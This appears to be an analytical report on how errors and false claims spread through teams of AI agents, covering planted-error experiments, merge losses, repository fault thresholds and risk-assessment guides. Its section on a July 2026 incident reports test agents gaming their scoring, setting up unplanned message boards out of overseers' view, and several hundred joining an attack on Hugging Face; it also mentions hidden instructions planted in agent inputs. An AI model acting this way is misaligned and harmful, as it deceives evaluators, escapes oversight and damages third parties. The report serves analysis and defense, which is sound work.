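The accuracy calculation assumes that each agent takes a majority vote among its own answer and its neighbors' answers. If every answer is independent and has a 65 percent chance of being right, an agent needs 16 neighbors for the majority to be right 90 percent of the time.

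To measure resistance to false claims, let q be the probability that an agent adopts a false claim after receiving it, and τ the average number of times an affected agent exposes each neighbor to the claim before dropping it. The reproduction number is then qτρ. Because all links are two-way, ρ is at least the lowest number of neighbors that any agent has. If every agent needs at least 16 neighbors, the reproduction number is therefore at least 16qτ however the links are arranged, and it equals 16qτ when every agent has exactly 16 neighbors.

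Niu and colleagues illustrate this with 32 agents and τ = 0.12. The table lists how many neighbors each agent can have if all agents have the same number.

| Chance of adopting the claim (q) | Reproduction number below 1 | Also 90 percent accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | Any number up to 31 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | Up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | Up to 12 | None |

In the last case, the designer has to make the agents more skeptical or more accurate, because changing the layout can't satisfy both requirements.

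The calculation assumes that each new link adds messages. If every agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbors, a new link leaves less for the others. The reproduction number is then the same for every layout in which each agent has someone to send to, which excludes DAGs because their last agent sends to no one. So a comparison of sparse and dense teams means little unless readers know whether the dense team also exchanges more messages.

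In simulations with q = 2/3, Niu and colleagues counted how often a claim reached at least 7 of the 32 agents. When the exposure per link was fixed, this happened in 27 percent of runs with 16 neighbors per agent and 58 percent with 30. When the total exposure per sender was fixed instead, the share of runs ranged from 16 to 28 percent across layouts, although the reproduction number was always 1.2.

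The accuracy requirement is probably too optimistic for real teams. Agents built on the same language model can make the same mistakes, so their wrong votes can have a common cause. Additional neighbors then improve the vote less than independent ones would, and a team might need more than 16 neighbors to reach 90 percent, or might be unable to reach it.

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six agents based on grok-4.3 and 36 invented tasks. They told each agent how reliable its own source was, and labeled the planted false report as 80 percent reliable. Only two of the six agents had a less reliable source. The model chose the more reliable source in all 420 decisions and answered that it was unsure when there was a tie, so on average a third of the exposed neighbors adopted the false report. This meant that an average of 0.67 neighbors were misled directly when there were two,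 1.33 when there were four and 1.67 when there were five. These results follow from the labels and the number of links, so they confirm that more links expose more agents but don't measure how readily grok-4.3 would accept an unlabeled false claim.

### What the results say about stronger models

Xie and colleagues do not name the model behind their agents, although their safeguard used GPT-4o-mini. None of the models named in the other experiments is among the strongest available in late 2026. Most of the teams had three to six agents, and they worked on short tasks with known answers or on brief pieces of writing. The measured transmission probabilities may not hold for stronger models, larger teams or projects that last for days.

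It isn't clear how these results would change with a stronger model. It may recognize more false claims, but it may also follow its instructions more faithfully, including any that contain an error. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the largest Qwen model was the most accurate in every workflow before an error was planted, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 percentage points of accuracy when the error was in the material they shared.

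## What is lost when one agent merges several inputs

Teams in the planted-error experiments failed when agents passed on a false claim, but a team can also fail when an agent leaves out a correct and necessary instruction. This can happen wherever one agent combines the work of several others into a single result, since the result rarely repeats everything in the inputs.

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three agents that prepare a software deployment. A configuration manager passes on the name of a verified container image, which is a packaged copy of the software. A security auditor, working from different information, names another image. A deployment engineer combines the two messages into a manifest, the file that tells the servers what to run. The manifest is complete and valid, but it doesn't include the verified image. Someone who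 checks only the manifest can't discover that the verified image was left out, because the file doesn't record what the engineer received.

### The tracer test

Mazumder and colleagues wrote 900 tasks in software engineering, server operations and data engineering to measure four kinds of failure, including this one. In 232 of the tasks, they gave one of the first agents a tracer, an unusual identifier that later agents should copy exactly. A program then searched every agent's output for it. Layers are numbered from 0, and the score is the number of the last layer in which the tracer appears, divided by the number of the final layer. In a chain of four agents, a tracer that reaches only the third scores 2/3.

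The teams had two to six agents in five layouts: a chain, a branching tree, a converging layout in which several agents feed one, a fully connected team, and custom graphs with loops. The table compares chains with converging layouts. A hop is one step from an agent to the next, and the drop rate is the share of hops where the tracer appeared in the sender's output but not in the receiver's.

| Model | Score, chain | Score, converging | Drop rate, chain | Drop rate, converging | Ratio of drop rates |
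|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97% | 82% | 3% | 16% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 64% | 8% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 76% | 49% | 16% | 33% | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48% | 21% | 40% | 65% | 1.6 |

The drop rates are a fairer comparison than the scores, because a loss at the last step of a three-agent chain still leaves a score of 1/2, while the same loss gives zero if two agents feed a third. The ratios between drop rates are rough because they come from few losses. Qwen's fivefold ratio comes from about 3 losses in 96 hops against 10 in 64.

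Layout was associated with 7 percent of the variance in tracer scores for Qwen, 15 percent for Gemini, 23 percent for GPT and 40 percent for Llama. These figures cover all five layouts, and much of the variance probably comes from custom graphs and fully connected teams, which don't need to forward messages through many agents. Custom graphs scored 90 to 99 percent, and fully connected teams scored 100 percent with every model. The scoring rule may have raised the fully connected teams' scores, because it numbers layers starting from agents that receive no messages, and these teams have no such agents. Among the other three layouts, the difference between chains and converging teams narrowly missed statistical significance for GPT 4.1 mini (p = 0.058), the only model with published pairwise tests.

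### Where the tracer disappears

Each model ran 45 converging tasks, and the tracer failed to reach the end in 90 of the 180 runs. In 47 of these, the merging agent received the tracer in one of its inputs but left it out of its output. In 22, the tracer never reached the merge, almost always because the first agent never wrote it down. In the remaining 21, it survived the merge but a later agent dropped it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information lost in messages from evidence that an agent receives but fails to use. About half of the failures in the converging tasks were clearly cases of an agent failing to use what it had received.

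In one recorded case, a GPT 4.1 mini agent merged three inputs into a plan for a data pipeline. One input required the team to keep raw data for 97 days and to disguise personal details. The plan covered the servers and the flow of data but left out both rules. In another case, one of two inputs required every container image to come from an approved private registry and labeled this rule a critical security constraint. The merging agent wrote a complete manifest that omitted the rule.

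Mazumder and colleagues explain such losses by saying that a merging agent drops content that only a minority of its inputs contain. This is plausible, but the agent might also drop a tracer because it has more text to read, or because a manifest has no obvious place for a policy label. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Under the rules for generating converging tasks, each agent sends its output to only one other, so a tracer that starts with one agent can reach a merge through only one input. To test the minority explanation, researchers would have to put the same tracer into one, two or all three inputs and compare the losses.

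Some losses may also be less serious than they look, because the program counts a tracer as lost even if the agent keeps the rule and omits only its label. To check for this, the researchers compared the words in the 47 outputs with the labels and found no overlap. But a comparison of three-letter sequences matched parts of labels, such as "registry", so the word test may have treated each label as a single word. If so, it would have missed an output that kept the registry rule in other terms.

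The layouts also had different tasks. The researchers wrote each task for a particular layout because real teams are built that way, and they balanced the layouts by subject and complexity. They did not run the same task in several layouts, so the converging tasks may have contained tracers that were easier to omit. All four models worked on the same tasks, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. The closest thing to an experiment on layout used only Llama, and the average tracer score fell from 73 to 61 and then 36 percent as the researchers increasingly isolated the agents from one another. This is evidence that connections matter, but it doesn't test merging.

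The benchmark also measured the share of responses that accepted a planted false statement. This share showed little consistent relationship to layout, and the association was statistically significant only for Llama. But every model's average was lowest in converging layouts, ranging from 7 percent for GPT to 26 percent for Llama. If merging agents tend to drop information that arrives through only one input, they would discard some false claims along with the necessary constraints.

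### Copies of one task and parts of a task

Whether merging makes a team more reliable depends on what the inputs are. Suppose three workers each have a 90 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent. If all three do the same task and the merging agent takes a majority vote, the team is right when at least two of them are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

If each worker instead does a different part and the result needs all three parts, the chance is

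0.9³ = 0.729.

The team fails in 2.8 percent of cases with copies and 27.1 percent with separate parts. With five workers, the chances of success are 99.1 and 59.0 percent, so adding workers helps in one case and hurts in the other. Both teams have the same propagation graph, with an arrow from each worker to the merging agent. In a fault tree, the copies need a two-out-of-three gate and the parts need an OR gate. (Workers that tend to fail together gain less from voting.)

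The tracer belongs with the separate parts, because no other agent has a copy of it. The deployment example is harder to classify. Both agents name an image, so the engineer could treat their messages as two votes on one question and get a tie. To choose correctly, the engineer needs to know that only one of the images has been verified.

A merging agent can also lose the benefit of having copies. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), an agent's blend of several answers lost to a single model's answer 82 percent of the time. Choosing the best answer worked much better, although the test covered only one round of blending by one model, Claude Sonnet.

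A merging agent that chooses one input can also choose badly. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) describes a mathematical problem for which GPT-4o proposed the same trivial answer, a list of identical numbers, in every run. The merging agent picked it regardless of what the other two models proposed. Across all the tasks in that study, merging did not reliably help or hurt.

When each input covers a different part of the task, the merging agent cannot choose between them by voting and can only try to keep what matters. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) applies a theorem from statistics to show that no merging rule can support better decisions than the full set of inputs would. A summary can support equally good decisions if it keeps all the relevant facts.

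### What survives several merges

In a large team, group leaders may merge their workers' findings before a final agent merges the leaders' reports. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models this as a tree. Each merging agent reads b inputs and keeps any finding with probability r(b), so a finding that passes through k merges survives with probability r(b)ᵏ. A full tree starts with bᵏ findings, and the average number that reach the end is

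bᵏ × r(b)ᵏ = (b × r(b))ᵏ.

Suppose every agent merges ten inputs, each containing one finding, and r is the chance that a finding survives a merge. If r is 0.2, one level delivers on average 2 of 10 findings, two levels deliver 4 of 100, and three deliver 8 of 1,000. If r is 0.05, the averages are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. When each agent merges b inputs, the average number of findings delivered grows with each added level if b × r(b) is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, much like the number of infections above or below a reproduction number of 1. If b × r(b) equals 1 at every merge, a tree delivers one finding on average, whatever its size or shape.

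He points out that the theory of noisy circuits has the same threshold, although it concerns whether redundant copies of a signal can outweigh the noise. When the inputs are different findings, passing the threshold means only that larger teams deliver more findings in total. Any particular finding still becomes less likely to survive with every level. At r = 0.2, it has a 20 percent chance of surviving one merge and a 4 percent chance of surviving two. If only one agent knows a safety constraint, the chance that this constraint survives matters more than the total number of findings delivered.

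To estimate r(b), He fitted the formula r(b) = C × b^(−δ) to records of 600 sessions in which an agent searched the web, and found C = 0.571 and δ = 0.34. With k levels of merging, the average number of findings delivered from N is then Cᵏ × N^(1−δ). The number of levels affects only the factor Cᵏ, and since C can't exceed 1, adding a level never increases the total. With 100 findings, a single agent that merges them all keeps about 12, while two levels of ten-way merges keep about 7.

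The formula is more general than the evidence for it, which comes from sessions where single agents chose among search results. A result that the agent rightly ignored counts as lost. The two constants also measure different things. C is the chance that the agent mentions a result in its next turn when the search returned only one, while δ is based on whether the agent ever opened a page. In the next-turn data, agents mentioned about a third of the results whether a search returned 5 or 41, so crowding hardly mattered. He acknowledges that one formula doesn't describe both patterns, and that a report from another agent is a different kind of object from a search result.

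The "integrity" in the paper's title refers to the final agent's context. If each item has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, an agent that reads 100 items has a 13 percent chance of reading no errors. An agent that instead reads ten summaries of ten items each has an 82 percent chance, but only if a summary is no more likely to be wrong than a single item. The planted-error experiments give reason to doubt this. If every error carried over into the summaries, the final agent would have the same 13 percent chance with two levels as with one.

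Extra levels can also save money. In He's records of coding sessions, doubling the number of rounds multiplied the tokens that an agent read by about 2.6. A team with two levels can therefore afford to collect more findings, and he estimates that it delivers more than a single agent for the same cost once the task involves about 400 findings.

### When dividing the work pays off

The 72.9 percent chance of success for three separate parts is lower than that of a majority vote, but a user with a large task has to compare it with the chance that one agent gets all three parts right. If that agent gets each part right 70 percent of the time, it completes the whole task in only 34 percent of cases. Dividing the work helps if it makes each part easier.

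*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams, giving both the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The study covered 180 combinations of model, layout and task when Kim and Liu (2026) summarized it under the same title for Google Research, and the current version covers 260.

On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent. Its workers could examine regulation, company filings and operations separately. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every team did worse than a single agent. The worst layout lowered the success rate from 57 to 17 percent. Its workers never communicated, and the last agent only joined their outputs together. On average across all tasks and layouts, teams did about as well as single agents.

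Kim and colleagues also report that teams of separate workers amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced, and not the increase in wrong answers. A single agent failed 53 percent of the tasks, while the teams of separate workers failed 63 percent, or 1.2 times as many. In the study's statistical model, the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on performance (p = 0.66).

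### Layout and failure type in recorded runs

In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for links between layout and failure in 851 recorded runs that others had labeled with 14 types of failure. The distribution of types differed across three layouts far more than chance would produce (χ² = 409.9). Agents in layered pipelines tended to withhold or ignore information. Teams with a central agent tended to fail at checking the result, and teams that shared one pool of messages tended to depart from the task's specification.

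But all the layered runs came from one software framework, ChatDev, all the centralized ones from Magentic, and all the shared-pool ones from MetaGPT, so the differences could come from the frameworks' instructions or typical tasks. Liu and colleagues also built four layouts within a single framework, with 102 runs of each, and describe the pattern as qualitatively consistent. They used those runs mainly to test whether a program could recognize the layout, and report no separate test of the link between layout and failure type.

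In the recorded runs, lost information was more typical of layered teams than of centralized ones, even though a central agent merges its workers' reports. This doesn't fully match the tracer test, but the two studies define their layouts and failures differently, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, the recorded runs don't confirm that teams lose the most information when merging.

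### Would a more capable model lose less?

Mazumder and colleagues conclude that "scaling model intelligence alone is no substitute for architecture" and that replacing the model can't by itself remove the loss at agents that merge inputs. Their results support the narrower claim that each of the four models they tested lost more in converging layouts than in chains.

Switching from Llama to Qwen cut the drop rate in converging layouts from 65 to 16 percent. Qwen's tracer score in converging layouts, 82 percent, was higher than GPT's in chains. The gap in drop rates between converging layouts and chains shrank from about 25 to 12 percentage points, although the ratio grew from 1.6 to 5.0 because losses fell proportionally more in chains. All four models were small or mid-sized, so the study can't show whether the gap would close with a frontier model.

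The loss could have been avoided with the same layout. In the 47 failures at a merge, the merging agent received the tracer in its input, and a more careful agent could have copied it.

A model's general ability may be a poor guide to how well it merges inputs. In *Attention-MoA* (2026), teams scored 91 percent with Claude-4.5-Sonnet as the merging agent but 78 percent with Gemini-2.5-Pro, even though Gemini performed strongly on its own.

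A stronger model can also make the merge unnecessary. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a later version of the study, reports that this threshold correctly predicted in 94 percent of test cases whether a team would help on two sets of programming and command-line tasks. Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule for choosing a layout, not a universal law. The best layout may therefore change as models improve, so a designer can't settle the layout before choosing the model.

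As a remedy, Mazumder and colleagues suggest that the merging agent explicitly repeat every constraint it received, which would not require changing the model or the layout. They have not yet tested this.

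## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: a route outside the design

In the experiments on teams of agents, researchers chose which agents could read one another's output. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing separately began exchanging messages through a service they all used. Several hundred of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI supplied the data METR used and drew on METR's findings for its own report, so agreement between the two accounts isn't independent confirmation.

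### Counts and dates

The agents were taking a test of cybersecurity skills. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, about 1,200 used the main message board from 8 to 13 July, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR's breakdown of the agents' posts from 7 to 13 July adds up to 70,288 messages and 5,161 files.

The figure of 700 is less certain. It comes from a language model that searched the agents' transcripts for attacks on Hugging Face or clear preparations for them. Some of the agents counted may have taken part only briefly. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They caught several errors in its work and expect others remain.

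| Date | Event | Days before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents in training begin to find one another's notes on a shared service. | 67 |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's responders to a message board. | 22 |
| 6 July | OpenAI replaces the service, which erases the messages. | 13 |
| 8 July | Agents start new message boards. | 11 |
| 11 July | The compromise of Hugging Face's systems begins. | 8 |
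| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. | 6 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. | 3 |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity. | 0 |

Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day. Detection therefore came eight days after the compromise began and eleven days after the first messages on the new boards.

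### The assumed graph and the observed one

Each agent ran in its own isolated environment, but many could fetch software packages from a shared service, H. The diagram shows four agents. Each line in the observed graph stands for two arrows, one in each direction.

```
   Assumed                Observed

   A       B              A       B
                           \     /
                            \   /
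                              H
                            /   \
                           /     \
   C       D              C       D
```

The assumed graph has no arrows between agents. If an analyst had added the service, H, the graph would have had arrows only from H to the agents. A faulty package could then have affected all the agents as a common cause, but no agent could have affected another. Once agents could also leave messages on the service, there were arrows from the agents to H, and any agent could reach any other in two steps.

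Connecting n agents this way takes 2n arrows but creates up to n(n − 1) ordered pairs in which one agent can affect another. Four agents need 8 arrows and have up to 12 such pairs, while 1,200 agents need 2,400 arrows and have up to 1,438,800. The agents and the service form a single strongly connected component, so merging them into one node would put the whole incident inside that node.

The actual number of pairs is lower because a message can affect only agents that read it later. The board stored messages, so an agent could influence another that started after it had stopped. If no two agents had run at the same time, influence could have run only from earlier agents to later ones, which would halve the number of pairs. Agents also read selectively. METR identified about 25,000 messages addressed to particular agents. Even if each had gone to a different pair, they would have covered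 less than 2 percent of the possible pairs.

In the star-shaped teams that Xie and colleagues tested, the central agent could reject a worker's false claim. The service stored whatever the agents posted, so a message from any agent was available to all the others.

### Contagion or common cause?

Copies of one model may act alike without communicating. METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model and that the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had similar tasks, and the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of these tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Many agents therefore had the same reason to look for another way to pass. The shared model and tasks would be a common cause if the agents all turned to Hugging Face for that reason alone, but it would be contagion if an agent joined because of something another agent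 posted.

A common cause probably explains much of how the message boards began. Agents had started another board about five hours before the main one, but the agent that founded the main board didn't know about it. OpenAI had erased the messages on the older board, so they couldn't have prompted the new ones. But OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model while agents were using an earlier board, so the copies may have learned the habit in training.

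The timing of the attack suggests contagion. On 11 July, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part when one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems and another posted a reproduction of it. Participation then rose rapidly to over 90 percent, although the agents' model and tasks hadn't changed that morning. Most agents joined on the same day, and newcomers to the board joined soon after arriving. If each agent had found the attack through its own work, agents that started on different days would probably have joined on different days.

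METR also traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. For 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages, it found the exact action that wrote the message. In some transcripts, an agent reads a post, drops its current project and uses details from the post that it is very unlikely to have invented. These details serve the same purpose as the tracers in the experiments on merging. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

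The agents' stated reasons suggest that both explanations apply. A language model labeled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with some agents giving more than one. Ninety-seven cited getting information about how the test was scored, 25 cited an assignment or dividing up the work, and 21 cited helping other agents. METR didn't check these labels in detail. The tasks explain why nearly all the agents sought information about the scoring, but not why so many joined within the same hour.

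The same behavior can also arise both independently and by copying. On 9 July, an agent created a personal inbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. A third agent later looked at someone else's inbox and copied the idea. Counting the agents with inboxes wouldn't show which had copied the idea and which had come up with it themselves.

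A common cause can also make contagion easier. METR often saw agents understand very terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of similar models with similar tasks. If an agent attacks only when it has both the inclination and a message telling it how, the two causes are inputs to an AND gate. Removing either would prevent the attack, so the 700 participants can't be divided into those who joined through contagion and those who joined through a common cause.

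At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and all eleven main coordinators that METR identified had stopped by early that morning. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs, so the decline in activity doesn't show that the spread was dying out on its own.

### A comparison that could separate them

OpenAI chose the transcripts for METR by searching for contact with the board or signs of the intrusion, so METR had no comparison group of similar agents that never saw the board. Tens of thousands of other agents took the same test, and knowing how many of them tried to attack Hugging Face would help. But that comparison would be biased if agents already looking for a way around their tasks were more likely to find the board.

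An experiment could avoid this bias by randomly assigning copies of the same model, with the same tasks, to groups with or without a message board. It would need a simulated attack target. If 60 percent of agents attacked in groups with a board and only 2 percent in groups without one, communication would be necessary for most attacks. If that second figure were 55 percent instead, a common cause would be enough to explain most of them.

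Agents that share a board influence one another, so each group counts as a single observation. Forty groups of 50 agents would provide much better evidence than one board with 1,000 agents and 1,000 agents working alone. Some groups could have a board with a fixed set of posts and no way to reply. This would show whether one widely read message is enough to spread an idea or whether agents have to pass it on.

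The existing records can't fully replace such an experiment. METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. When it tested the method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but one was off by about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show a rise over several hours, but often not to show which of two agents acted first.

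### A threshold for agents that share files

Coding agents can also affect one another through shared resources, without exchanging messages. Russo (2026) models this in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* for agents that propose changes to the same software repository. Two changes contend if they are open at the same time and modify the same file. A change's contention degree, k, is the number of other changes it contends with.

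Russo describes a billing program in which one change wrongly excludes the last day of a billing period. An agent working on a second change takes in the new code, sees its own test fail, and makes the test pass by excluding the last day in its own change too. Reversing the first change no longer fixes the program, because the second contains the same error. If the second change had only failed its test, repairing the first would have been enough, and the first would have been a common cause.

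The crossing probability, q, is the chance that a fault passes from one change to another in contention with it. For this to happen, the second change must take in the faulty code, build on the fault, and pass review. If the chances of these steps are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, each given that the previous one happened, q is 0.03.

Following a link tends to lead to a change that has many other links. The number of onward links therefore averages not k − 1 but

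κ = (average of k² − average of k) / average of k.

Suppose one large change contends with nine small ones that don't contend with one another. The average of k is 1.8 and the average of k² is 9, so κ is 4. As in the branching process for blackouts, a fault's spread can sustain itself once the reproduction number, qκ, exceeds 1, so the threshold for q is 1/κ, or 25 percent here. This threshold applies to a large random network with the same mix of degrees, since no fault in the actual group of ten can travel more than two links.

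The message board can be treated as a file that all n agents modify at once. Every agent then contends with n − 1 others, κ is n − 2, and the threshold is 1/(n − 2). For 1,200 agents, that is 0.08 percent. This is only an illustration, because the agents weren't all active at the same time and didn't read every message.

Russo calculated thresholds from 33,105 changes that coding agents proposed in 2,731 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. In 1,972 of the repositories, no changes contended. The formula gives a threshold for 472 repositories, with a median of 56 percent. Thirteen of these had thresholds below 5 percent, but they contained 42.5 percent of all the changes. One company's coding agent wrote 95.9 percent of the changes in those 13.

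The lowest threshold for any repository was 0.35 percent. With q at 0.03, the reproduction number in that repository would be 8.5, while in one with a threshold of 5 percent it would be 0.6. The same care in reviewing changes could therefore contain faults in the second repository but not in the first.

Nobody has yet measured q, so these figures don't show that faults are spreading in any of the repositories. Russo tried to estimate it by planting faults in 20 pairs of recorded changes, but none met the conditions for a valid measurement. A recorded change can't react to a new fault as an agent would. In the repository with the lowest threshold, 96 percent of the contention involves documentation and files for automated testing, which may transmit faults less often than program code.

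The graph also leaves out the order of events. If changes A, B and C merge one after another, and each overlaps only with the next, a fault can travel from A to C but not from C to A. Pooling seven months of work makes some changes look more connected than they were at any one time. The highest contention degree was 731, although no repository had more than 139 changes open at once.

The threshold does not guarantee safety either. In Russo's simulations, spread became self-sustaining at a higher q than the formula predicts, but a dense group inside a sparse repository can sustain spread even when the repository as a whole appears safe. The model also leaves out faults that travel through messages, calls between files, or code that has already merged.

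### Keeping the graph current

Agents can add connections after an analyst has drawn the graph. For each connection, Russo therefore records whether agents may use it, whether they do use it, and whether they created or repurposed it. If the records don't show a connection, Russo treats it as unknown rather than absent.

Tracking shared resources is easier than tracking pairs of agents. For each resource, an analyst can record which agents can write to it and which can read from it. If A can write where B can read, the analyst adds an arrow from A to B to the graph. With 1,200 agents and five resources, the read and write records take 12,000 entries, while recording every ordered pair of agents would take more than 1.4 million. The analyst can find the intended routes in the permissions and may find others in activity logs.

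The graph may need updating within hours. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. If all of them could also read the board, the number of connected pairs grew from 2,756 to 5,700 between the third and sixth hours. Updating the graph whenever an agent first writes to a resource that others can read is safer than updating it daily, which could have missed the whole early period.

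When a route is closed, an analyst should mark it as closed but keep the possibility of another route in the graph, at least while the agents still have the same reasons to communicate. OpenAI replaced the shared service on 6 July, and two days later agents were communicating through the new one. METR also found that a small share of the messages traveled outside the main board.

People who make decisions about the system also need to see the updated graph. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and didn't act on others. On 27 June, responders had already linked unusual network activity to agents using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognize the board's existence or significance in early July, when the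 company took measures to secure the service.

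## Assessing an AI agent deployment before it runs

After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could search the agents' transcripts to see how it had spread. An organization deciding whether to launch a team of agents has only a design and some test results. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, has published two guides to assessing such teams, both with support from the Australian government.

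### Failure modes, risk factors and controls

The earlier guide covers agents that a single organization controls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six failure modes:

- Cascading reliability failure: other agents accept one agent's error and build on it.
- Communication failure: agents misread messages or leave out information.
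- Monoculture collapse: agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Conformity bias: agents repeat an error because others have stated it.
- Deficient theory of mind: an agent is wrong about what another knows or will do.
- Mixed motives: agents pursue separate targets that conflict.

In one example of a cascade, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks.

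The later guide, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), adds agents that work across organizations, either under agreed rules or on the open internet. It also separates failure modes from risk factors, the conditions that make failures more likely. Monoculture and conformity bias are now risk factors, and the failure they cause is "false consensus". This distinction helps before launch, because an analyst can see from the design that two agents share a model, but can observe false consensus only when the agents run.

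The main risk factors for cascades are free-text messages between agents, a shared model, and no check of the final output against the user's original task. To prevent cascades, Reid and colleagues suggest using fixed data fields for messages, checking the final output, mixing models, and using an ordinary workflow where the task doesn't need agents. To limit the damage, they suggest screening for implausible values at each handoff and saving earlier states the team can restore.

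There is stronger evidence that these failures happen than that the controls prevent them. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which about a third of failures in teams of agents came from poor coordination. They also cite a study in which Barrak tested a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors they received. Reid and colleagues say the controls could work in principle, but they mostly don't give measurements of how much each one helps. In interviews, they found that few companies yet connect agents deliberately, and they note that failures often go unreported. Their guide is therefore more useful as a checklist than for estimating probabilities.

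OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes cascading failures in its 2026 list for AI agents. Henderson and Nagpal's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, an early draft of that entry, defines a cascading failure as a single error that spreads from one agent to another until it causes system-wide harm. The error can be a false statement by a model, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a compromised memory. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes the published entry similarly.

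OWASP's category is broader than the Gradient Institute's in that it includes attacks. Reid and colleagues treat malicious instructions that spread between agents as a separate failure mode, "cascading infection". But a definition that starts with one error in one agent doesn't cover two agents that make the same mistake independently, or a harmful result that occurs without any agent making an error, so an assessment that looked only for cascades could miss both.

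### An invoice system on paper

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a year, of which 200 are bad (forged, duplicated or entered with a wrong amount). It plans to process them with four agents that use the same language model, a payment tool and a shared memory. In the propagation graph, D is money lost on a bad invoice.

```
          +---> A ---+
          |          v
   I -----+          M --+--> T ---> D
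   ^      |          ^   |
   |      +---> B ---+   |
   |                     |
   +-------- R <---------+
```

| Part | Job | When it passes on a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent (I) | Extracts the supplier, amount and bank account, and adds what the memory holds about the supplier | Whenever the invoice or the memory contains one, since it doesn't judge invoices |
| Checking agents (A and B) | Approve the invoice or object to it | When the agent misses the problem |
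| Merging agent (M) | Orders payment if neither checker objects, and stores the supplier's details | When both checkers miss the problem, or when it overlooks an objection |
| Payment tool (T) | Pays what M orders | Whenever M orders a bad payment |
| Shared memory (R) | Keeps what M stores | Whenever M stores a false entry |

I is a branch because its errors reach both checkers. M is a convergence because errors from both checkers reach it, and it is also a branch because its errors reach both the payment tool and the memory. The memory closes a loop from I through either checker to M, then through R and back to I. I, the two checkers, M and R therefore form one strongly connected component. T and D are downstream of this component and are shared descendants of the two checkers.

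The diagram leaves out the language model, a common cause with an arrow to each of the four agents. It also leaves out an arrow from the suppliers' documents to I. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can wrongly assume it controls a whole system when its suppliers or customers also use agents. An invoice might contain hidden instructions as well as a false amount. Over 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant such instructions. Agents may also create routes that nobody planned, as they did before the Hugging Face attack.

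No single method suits every part of this graph.

| Feature | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Branch at I | How far does a misread invoice spread? | Plant errors in a test system and trace them |
| Convergence at M | How often do both checkers miss a problem? | Fault tree with a beta factor |
| Shared descendants T and D | How much money is lost? | Count each payment once |
| Loop through R | Does one false entry lead to more? | Copy the graph for each successive invoice and estimate the reproduction number |
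| Each part | What happens if it fails? | Failure modes and effects analysis |
| Commands and feedback | Can harm occur when nothing fails? | System-Theoretic Process Analysis |

### Two checkers that miss the same invoices

Suppose tests show that each checker misses 10 percent of bad invoices. If the misses were independent, 1 percent of bad invoices would get past both, or 2 of the 200 each year. But A and B use the same model and read the same extract from the intake agent, so they probably miss many of the same invoices.

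The beta-factor model, which the NASA handbook applied to three redundant components, was proposed by Karl Fleming in 1975 for nuclear reactors. If Q is the chance that one part fails, β is the fraction of failures that disable every copy at once, and the rest are independent, the chance that two copies fail together is

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

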